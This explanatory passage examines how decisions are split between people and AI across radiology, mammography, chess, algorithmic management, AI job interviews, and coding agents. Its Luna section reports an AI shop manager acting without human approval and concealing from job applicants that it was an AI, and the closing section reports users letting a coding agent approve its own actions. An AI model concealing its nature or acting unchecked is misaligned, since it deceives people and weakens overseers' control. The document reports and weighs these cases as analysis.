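If people combine evidence badly, a hospital may do better to keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. In the invented example below, the AI's confidence is high for 60 of 100 X-rays and low for the other 40.

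| Who decides | Correct when the AI is confident | Correct when the AI is unsure | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 65% | 83 |
| Radiologist alone | 85% | 75% | 81 |
| Radiologist with AI on every case | 90% | 70% | 82 |
| AI takes the confident cases, radiologist the rest | 95% | 75% | 87 |

In the last arrangement, the radiologist and the AI together do better than either would alone, even though they never judge the same X-ray. Each group of cases goes to whichever of them is better at it, whereas judging every case together would average their strengths and weaknesses in each group.

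Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best way to assign X-rays to radiologists, AI or both when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They counted $10 for each X-ray a radiologist reads. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If missing one is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence perfectly, joint judgement would have been best much more often. The case for having either the AI or the radiologist decide alone therefore depends on radiologists' difficulty in combining evidence, which training might reduce.

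The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they received only the cases the AI found difficult. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) directly tested dividing cases between people and an AI in an experiment where members of the public judged whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave the rest to people along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference under this policy, but when people had to judge every statement, seeing it significantly improved their accuracy.

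When software uses a threshold to choose which X-rays go to a radiologist, the radiologist has the final say on only those X-rays. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore reduce the radiologist's authority without overruling any diagnoses, by setting it so that the software sends fewer X-rays.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a new way of dividing mammogram reading between radiologists and software on real patients. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, though Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

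*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

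| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is the most important result, because these include the ones the readers missed. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out a rate more than 20 per cent higher, but it did not show an improvement. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

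The evidence on detection grew stronger as the trial continued. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, the AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also gives a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced the number that appeared before the next screening by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help settle whether it is.

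MASAI clearly meets the lower standard, even against a demanding comparison with two unaided radiologists. The AI-supported side also needed much less human work. But no group relied on the AI alone, so the trial does not test complementarity.

The trial also cannot show which change mattered, because the AI both allocated the radiologists' attention and marked places to look, and the trial did not separate the two. Mammography also differs from chest X-rays in ways unrelated to the division of labour. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out, but people made the decision. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

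### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest history of people and strong machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first prominent match of what Kasparov called advanced chess. Each player had a computer beside him, and the six-game match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, which is plausible, but six games are little evidence.

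In the freestyle chess tournaments of the mid-2000s, players could use any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won the first big one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with computers could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine. The story is often used to argue for partnership, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single tournament, which someone would have won even if process made no difference.

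Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measured the quality of play more systematically in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a newer chess program, Stockfish 4, to check 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, along with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's top-rated move, but just under half of them when ranked by the average size of their errors.

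So human help may have added something in those years, but the advantage depends on how it is measured. Many of the computers with the smallest errors played in matches that allowed more thinking time than the freestyle teams had, which favours the computers. Regan also compared play in different events, so we can't tell from his figures how the same engine on the same hardware would have done without its human partner.

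The date when people stopped adding strength is harder to find, and the evidence here is an informed observer's judgement rather than a measurement. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that engines had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. He recalled that the person's main role had usually been to choose between programs when they disagreed, and reported that a program now makes that choice.

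In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. An enthusiast in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, however, says that people and engines still research openings together. ChessBase sells a database of correspondence games. Top games now nearly always end in draws, so any human contribution is very hard to detect, because a player who simply copied the engine would probably draw too. The evidence is consistent with human help having faded in the decade or so after the freestyle tournaments, but it does not show exactly when.

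### How long partnership stays best

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, argue that developers should build AI to collaborate with experts on work that machines cannot yet do alone, which they expect to include much expert work for most of the next decade. They acknowledge that collaboration isn't always better, and point out that nobody wants to help an automatic gearbox change gear. They argue that the AI in the chest X-ray study was a poor assistant because its designers built it to replace a radiologist's reading. They say that the radiologists' accuracy "declined", but the study found no significant change on average. Their explanation may still be right, since the AI had no access to the patient's history and could not discuss a disagreement.

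The equation for settling disagreements suggests why partnership can be best for a time and then stop being best. A person can improve on the machine only when the person is right and the machine is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in h × (1 − a) of cases, or about 15 per cent of the hotel reviews. For a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, it happens in only 0.8 per cent of cases. When only one of them is right, it would be the machine 96 per cent of the time, so the person would have to defer almost always to avoid making the results worse. Unless the remaining errors are very expensive, the person's wages may cost more than the improvement is worth.

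The fact-checking research gives an early estimate of this change. Its experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than before, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They based the calculation on how people had responded to different estimates from the older model and did not run a new experiment. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, who might have added more.

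People's contribution can last longer when they have information that the machine lacks. In chess, everything relevant is on the board, but radiologists also had the patient's history, which was useful. The AI lacked this history mainly because privacy rules and the work of preparing records made it difficult to use for training. A hospital that solved those problems could remove much of the radiologists' advantage without making the AI any better at reading images.

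Chess may also exaggerate how quickly machines overtake the partnership in ordinary work. Its rules fix the goal, every game has an undisputed result, and an engine can easily play millions of games against itself. Employers often disagree about what counts as a good result, and they may learn the outcome of only some decisions, as courts do with bail. Machines will probably improve more slowly at such work. It will also be harder to tell when they have overtaken people, so an employer could keep the human partner too long or remove them too early.

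Even if the machine won all of these comparisons, that would only show that it was better at deciding individual cases. In the X-ray calculation, the share of cases that should go to the AI depended on how much a missed diagnosis costs. Agarwal and his co-authors tried values from a few dollars to many thousands because they could not determine the right one from their data. A hospital that let the AI read every X-ray would still have to choose a value for a missed diagnosis.

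## Software and AI systems that direct human workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning, timing, rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. The software may be as simple as a program that draws up a rota, and it usually serves aims that owners or senior managers have chosen. A radiologist can ignore an AI's estimate and still read the X-ray, but a ride-hailing driver who ignores the app gets no passengers.

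In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), Kellogg, Valentine and Christin review research from several disciplines on how employers use software to control workers. They build on Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. They find that software does each of these in two ways. It directs workers by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluates them by recording and rating what they do, and disciplines them by replacing some and rewarding others. Assembly lines and company rulebooks already did all three. But software can collect more kinds of data, respond at once and take in ratings from customers, and workers often find it harder to understand.

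### Assigning and timing the work

A ride-hailing company has to decide which driver to send to each passenger. Suppose two passengers request rides at the same moment and two drivers are free. These invented figures show how long each driver would take to reach each passenger.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

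If the software assigns the nearest free driver to each passenger in turn, A goes to passenger 1 and B to passenger 2, and the passengers wait 11 minutes in total. If it assigns both drivers together, A goes to passenger 2 and B to passenger 1, and the total wait falls to 7 minutes. The second plan is better for the passengers and the company, but driver A sees only an offer to collect the more distant passenger. If passenger 1 wanted a long, well-paid trip to the airport, A also loses money, because the calculation includes only waiting time, not drivers' earnings.

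In principle, A can refuse. But the research that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed found that Uber's app did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they accepted, so they could not easily judge whether a trip was worthwhile. (Uber has since started to show many drivers the destination and fare in advance.) Uber and Lyft also offered the next trip before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it switched back on when they next accepted a ride. Higher "surge" fares encouraged drivers to go to busy areas without an order to do so, though drivers found the surges erratic.

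Warehouse software can determine where every item is stored. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system puts goods on whichever shelves have room, so books might sit beside saucepans. This saves space, but stock clerks who once knew the shelves by heart now need the software to find items, and they had no way to find them when the system broke down.

Handheld scanners also let the software time each task. A quota of 100 items an hour allows 36 seconds for each. If the clock keeps running during a six-minute toilet break, the worker must pick an item every 32 seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up. Frederick Taylor's planners set times for tasks too, but they could not check every worker every minute.

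### Rating, disciplining and dismissing

Uber asks passengers to rate drivers from one to five stars, and a driver whose average falls below a local minimum can lose access to the app. Suppose the minimum is 4.6. If every passenger gives either five stars or one, then

average rating = 5 − 4 × share of one-star ratings

and the driver reaches the minimum when one passenger in ten gives one star. If the unhappy passengers give four stars instead, the driver reaches it when 40 per cent of them do so. A passenger may think of four stars as a compliment, but a driver who receives too many could lose the job. The passengers do part of a supervisor's work for free, while the company decides what the ratings mean.

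Software can respond to data about workers before any manager looks at the data. Kellogg and colleagues report that Uber used data on braking and acceleration to suggest when drivers might need rest, and pressed drivers to go home if three passengers in a row said they had felt unsafe. Upwork, a website for freelance work, hid the profiles of freelancers who had not worked for 30 days. Although nobody had dismissed them, they could not get new work through the site until clients could see their profiles again.

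Amazon has used software in its warehouses that starts the dismissal process itself. In 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. Amazon's lawyer wrote that the system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, so people kept formal authority over dismissals. Their real authority depended on how often they overrode it, which the documents do not establish.

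Automatic penalties don't require sophisticated software. *Target is starting to track employees' unexcused lateness and absences* (Burleigh, 2026) describes a points system at Target, a US retail chain, under which workers who collect 12 points lose their jobs. A supervisor could keep count on paper, but computers make such rules cheaper to apply to thousands of people and make it easier for managers to say they had no control over the decision.

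### How many firms use it

Kellogg and her co-authors drew many of their examples from online platforms, but the practice has spread well beyond them. The main international evidence comes from a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, published in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

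About 90 per cent of US firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*. Japan was much lower, at about 40 per cent. These figures include some very ordinary software. The OECD asked about 15 uses in three groups:

| Function | Uses covered by the survey |
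|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules, activities or clients; giving task instructions |
| Monitoring | Tracking completed work, hours, speed, location, the content or tone of messages and calls, fatigue, and health and safety |
| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalising poor performance, keeping a leaderboard |

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* counts a firm as a user whether it only records working hours by computer or sets every worker's targets and penalties by algorithm. Evaluation tools, which come closest to a manager's judgement, were very common only in the United States. The survey did not include dismissal among its 15 uses, so it does not measure how often software ends someone's employment.

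Managers surveyed for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* generally thought that the tools improved their decisions, and often their own job satisfaction. But they also worried about unclear accountability, inadequate protection of workers' health, and tools whose logic they could not easily follow. The last worry matters for managers' own authority, since they can hardly reject a recommendation they do not understand. The survey did not ask the workers under them, who might have rated the improvement differently.

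### Autonomy, pay and safety

Ride-hailing drivers have little control over fares or which trips the app offers them, but they can decide when to work. M. Keith Chen and three other economists estimated in 2019 that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from this arrangement as they would have from a less flexible one, after allowing for the value of their time. The estimate relies on data from Uber, where Chen had worked, and on a model of how drivers value their time. But it helps to explain why people might choose to be managed by software rather than by a person who insists on fixed shifts.

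The evidence on pay is less favourable. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a new variable pricing system in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, and drivers' hourly earnings fell in real terms. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a growing number of drivers. Software does not have to lower pay, since Uber could have used the same system to pay drivers more.

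Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and found that robots were associated with about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones. Robots bring shelves to the workers, so people walk and climb less, but they have to repeat the same movements faster. The researchers attributed the increase in minor injuries partly to this faster pace. If so, lowering workers' quotas could avoid some of the strain while keeping much of the safety benefit.

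The majority staff of a US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that an internal Amazon study had linked the pace of work to injuries, and that the company had declined to adopt changes its own team recommended. Amazon rejected the committee's account and said the study's findings were wrong. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the dispute because Amazon holds the detailed records of how fast people worked and when they got hurt.

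Employers can also give workers some say before installing the software. An OECD presentation on AI at work reports better outcomes for workers whose employers consult them about its use, though these employers may also treat their staff better in other ways.

### How workers get around the software

Workers under algorithmic management still resist it, as factory workers resisted earlier methods of control. Kellogg and colleagues call this resistance "algoactivism", which ranges from individual tricks to lawsuits.

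Some workers exploit the rules of the software that directs them. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told a local television station that they switched off their apps together just before flights landed, waited for the software to detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares, then switched them back on. In 2020, Bloomberg reported that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside a Whole Foods shop, apparently believing that a phone a few metres closer would receive orders a moment before their rivals' phones. This mostly took work from other drivers, whereas the airport drivers were cooperating against the company.

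Other workers pretend to comply. Kellogg and colleagues describe salespeople at a telecommunications company whose employer gave them a program that recommended which customers to approach. The program gave no reasons for its recommendations, which often conflicted with the salespeople's own judgement. Because they were paid on commission, a bad recommendation could cost them money. They pretended to use the program but relied on their own judgement, and so kept real authority over their sales calls for a while. The employer still had the formal authority to dismiss them, and it eventually fired many of them.

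Workers' tricks can change what the software does on a particular day, but they rarely change the goals it is set up to meet. In these examples, the owners or managers decided whether the system should favour short waits, low costs or high sales. The driver and the warehouse worker now work under the direction of a machine set up to meet those goals, and the owners or managers have become more powerful.

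### Job interviews by machine

Recruitment is a useful test of how much of a manager's work a machine can do while people keep the final decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human interviewers and asked its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test. A human recruiter reviewed every applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

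The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

| Outcome among all applicants in the group | Effect of an AI interviewer |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 12% more likely (9.73% compared with 8.70%) |
| Started the job | 18% more likely |
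| Still employed after a month | 17% more likely |

The first row amounts to about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. The number of people still employed after a month rose by slightly more than the number of offers, so there is no sign that recruiters simply became more generous. If they had, the extra hires should have been worse and left sooner. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired in a revised version of the paper.

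The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel think it did better because it was more consistent. When many human interviewers ask the same questions in slightly different ways, the interviews vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants. The transcripts modestly support this explanation, since 42 per cent of AI interviews and 39 per cent of human ones met the researchers' standard for being comprehensive. Recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently. They reviewed either the AI's interviews or their own, so they always knew who had asked the questions. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, and this extra attention may have helped some applicants.

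Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study was completed, which is a reason to replicate it elsewhere, although he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance.

Recruiters kept the right to choose and much of the real authority. They gave higher scores to interviews conducted by the AI, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. This suggests they weighed the machine's information rather than just accepting it. However, the choice of questions still influences the decision. If the interviewer does not ask about an applicant's experience of calming angry customers, the recruiter will not hear about it, and the transcript will not show that it is missing.

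When applicants in the Philippines could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer, but they knew that a person would make the decision either way. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between imaginary hiring systems that differed in features such as accuracy, who made the decision and whether applicants could appeal. Human involvement mattered more to the job seekers than any other feature of the procedure. The results may differ because people are happy to let a machine ask the questions but object to a machine rejecting them. However, the two studies also differ in country, and only one involved real jobs.

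### The shop that Luna runs

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, has given an agent called Luna most of a manager's job at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 1 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models and works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

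Luna chose the visual style of the shop's name, the prices, the opening hours and the stock of books, candles, games and prints. It also commissioned a mural. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared Luna's role to that of a chief executive. A blog post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that the agent made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Its examples are orders for tinned seafood and changes to employees' schedules, which no human had approved first. When a checkout tool broke, the agent referred the problem to what it calls the Board. An AI's description of its own work is weak evidence, but the orders that arrived at the shop suggest that nobody was checking Luna's decisions very closely.

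Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, for example, and put the 999 left over on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront in San Francisco. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It drew its logo differently each time. The shop made sales but no profit, and its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Some of the money spent went on setting up the shop, so the fall in the balance is weak evidence of how Luna would compare with a human manager over several years. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit.

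Luna also hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. The Next Web reports that Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, and that its stated reason for leaving this out of the advertisement was that it would "likely deter good applicants". Unlike Anna's applicants, who knew they were talking to a machine and that a person would decide, some of Luna's applicants may not have known that they were talking to a machine or that it would decide whom to hire.

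However, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. Its launch announcement promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, though Fortune (2026) notes that the company added "for now" to that promise.

### Seventeen late arrivals

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People did several of the important steps, according to descriptions of the company's account and the conversation logs in The Next Web and Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026).

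| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance policy | Luna |
| Gave warnings and arranged extra training | Luna |
| Lost track of the policy while the lateness continued | Luna |
| Told Luna to search its memory for the policy and asked whether the worker was still a good fit | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker | Andon Labs staff |

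Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge from us", and the nudge was quite strong. Staff picked out one worker, reminded Luna of the rule this worker had broken, and asked whether the worker should stay. A human manager asked the same question by the owner could probably guess the expected answer. Luna's reply is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done alone, and its record over the previous months suggests it would have done nothing.

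Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The incident does little to support the fear that AI managers will be especially ruthless. But Luna protected the worker only by accident, because its memory was poor. Target's points system would have kept applying its rules, and a shop could easily connect such a system to an agent like Luna. In a post quoted by NDTV, the company said that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time and that most models would have made the same decision. The Next Web names an older model, Sonnet 4.6. Whichever model it was, one dismissal cannot show what most models would do.

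The published account does not show whether Luna could have saved the worker's job by recommending a second chance. Petersson said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, which suggests it might have accepted either recommendation. If so, Luna had some real authority over the outcome once staff had raised the matter, even though it had no formal right to dismiss anyone. If the staff had already decided, its recommendation had no effect.

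### Which powers had passed to Luna

The four powers of a senior partner had passed to Luna to very different degrees.

| Power | What Luna had | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The choice of what kind of shop to run | Andon Labs set the goal of making a profit |
| Defining the tasks | Stock, opening hours, rotas and the staff handbook | Andon Labs chose the agent's tools and budget |
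| Taking the final decision | Most orders, prices and job offers | Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
| Stopping the other | Little beyond recommending dismissal | Andon Labs could intervene or end the experiment |

Luna had the most authority over defining tasks. It decided what to sell and hired people without asking for approval, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that every decision of consequence had followed a human prompt. Moneywise also reports that Luna tightened the handbook's rules on phones after observing an employee using a smartphone during a quiet period. The change was small, but Petersson said it felt "dystopian".

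Andon Labs could stop Luna at any time, but the shop had trouble working without it. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs in June while Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee to accept cash, card or electronic payments. The customers then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs could have given the employee a card reader and permission to use it, so that the shop could still sell things when Luna was offline.

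The workers had little formal authority over the shop but a lot of freedom in practice. One told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Luna could watch its staff through cameras but was not very good at managing them, whereas drivers and warehouse workers face software that measures them constantly and serves an established business.

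Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with another AI manager, Mona, which the staff had to correct more directly. Mona had the authority to order supplies but depended on the staff to know what the café could do with them. Willison (2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

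### Errands for AI agents

Luna hired employees for a shop, but AI agents can also hire people for single errands, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. They can do this through RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026. People list their location, skills and hourly rate. An agent can search the list, give instructions and arrange payment through software, so in principle it can get physical tasks done that it can't do itself.

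The site claimed tens of thousands of registrations within days, but registering takes a few minutes and requires no commitment. The number of errands completed and paid for would better measure the site's importance. If, hypothetically, 50,000 people registered and agents posted 500 errands a week, the average person would get one errand about every two years. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services on the site for two days that month and earned nothing. The work he found was largely publicity for AI start-ups, including an offer to deliver flowers to Anthropic as a marketing stunt.

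One reporter's experience may not be typical, and the market may have grown since, but it shows why the number of agents posting errands would also be misleading. An agent may choose the person who delivers the flowers and write the instructions, while a start-up's founder decides that the flowers should go to Anthropic, pays for them and can cancel the order.

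## Who decides what when people work with AI agents

Few people work for an agent like Luna. Far more give an agent instructions and wait for the result, as programmers do all day. Their sessions leave a written record, so researchers can examine who made which decisions.

The most direct measurement is *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

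### Planning and execution in coding sessions

In a session, the user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has something to report. The user then types the next request. A typical session has about four of these rounds. Each request leads to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Anthropic had an AI model list every meaningful decision in each session and label it as planning or execution. Planning decisions settled what to do, which approach to take or what counted as done. Execution decisions settled which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to either the user or Claude, which gave every session two percentages.

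Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that emails customers when an order is late. She decides that "late" means three days and that the email should apologise without offering a refund. Claude decides how to store the dates and which commands will test the program. If the model lists 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the session matches the averages, she made 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions. She made most of the planning decisions but only 15 of all 50, or 30 per cent.

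Neither percentage reflects how important each decision is. Refusing refunds could drive away the shop's customers, but it counts as one planning decision, just as choosing a subject line does. A user could make 70 per cent of the planning decisions and still leave the three most important ones to Claude.

Crediting each decision to one party also hides the other's influence. If Claude offers two designs and the owner picks one, Claude has shaped her decision by choosing the options. She has formal authority over the design, but her real authority depends on whether she could have thought of a third design herself.

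The pattern changed with the user's expertise, which Claude rated from the transcript on a five-point scale. The rating was for expertise in the task, not the user's profession, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per request | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per request | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
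| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Experts got more work out of each instruction, but they did not necessarily give up more control. A precise request can settle many details in advance and still leave the agent with a long list of things to do. Yet the longest chains of actions, about 16 per request, came from sessions in which Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. A long run of unsupervised actions may therefore come from a user who knows exactly what she wants or from one who has left the planning to the agent.

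The evidence linking expertise to success is weaker than the table suggests. Both ratings came from the same transcript, and Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore have looked more expert because the session went well. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, which accounts for some other explanations but not this one.

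Profession made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. If that holds up, some planning authority is moving from programmers to people in other jobs. An accountant who once had to describe the script she wanted to a programmer, and accept the programmer's view of what was feasible, can now direct the work herself.

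Two larger problems call for caution. A model did all the classifying. Its labels for the type of work agreed with automatic records of code changes more than 90 per cent of the time, but those records cannot show who made a decision. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, in which a schedule or another program starts the agent and nobody takes turns with it, though the company describes this as a substantial share of activity. If non-interactive use involved as many planning decisions as the interactive sessions, and people made only 30 per cent of those extra decisions, the human share of all planning decisions would be 50 per cent instead of 70.

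### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how closely people supervise Claude Code. The agent normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can let it approve its own actions automatically. By the company's count, new users did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

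On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, automatic approval moves the agent from level 5, where it waits for consent, to around level 7, where it acts and then informs the person. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one, but once they switch the requests off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Some of experienced users' extra interruptions probably replace refusals, so they aren't proof that these users were watching more closely.

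Still, the combination of automatic approval and continued interruptions is more encouraging than automatic approval alone. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, as people tend to do with reliable machines, interruptions should have fallen. But people who found the agent unreliable may have given up before they gained much experience, which weakens the comparison. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

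On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people stopped it. These pauses are useful when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but they do not protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

### A scale for automated research

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research and have begun to publish figures on who does the work. The scale they use comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. O\*NET is the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Epoch AI found O\*NET's descriptions too broad for this purpose, so it divided AI research into more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic adds the letters AL, for automation level, to the ratings.

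| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional help with looking things up or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
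| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and asked readers for better methods.

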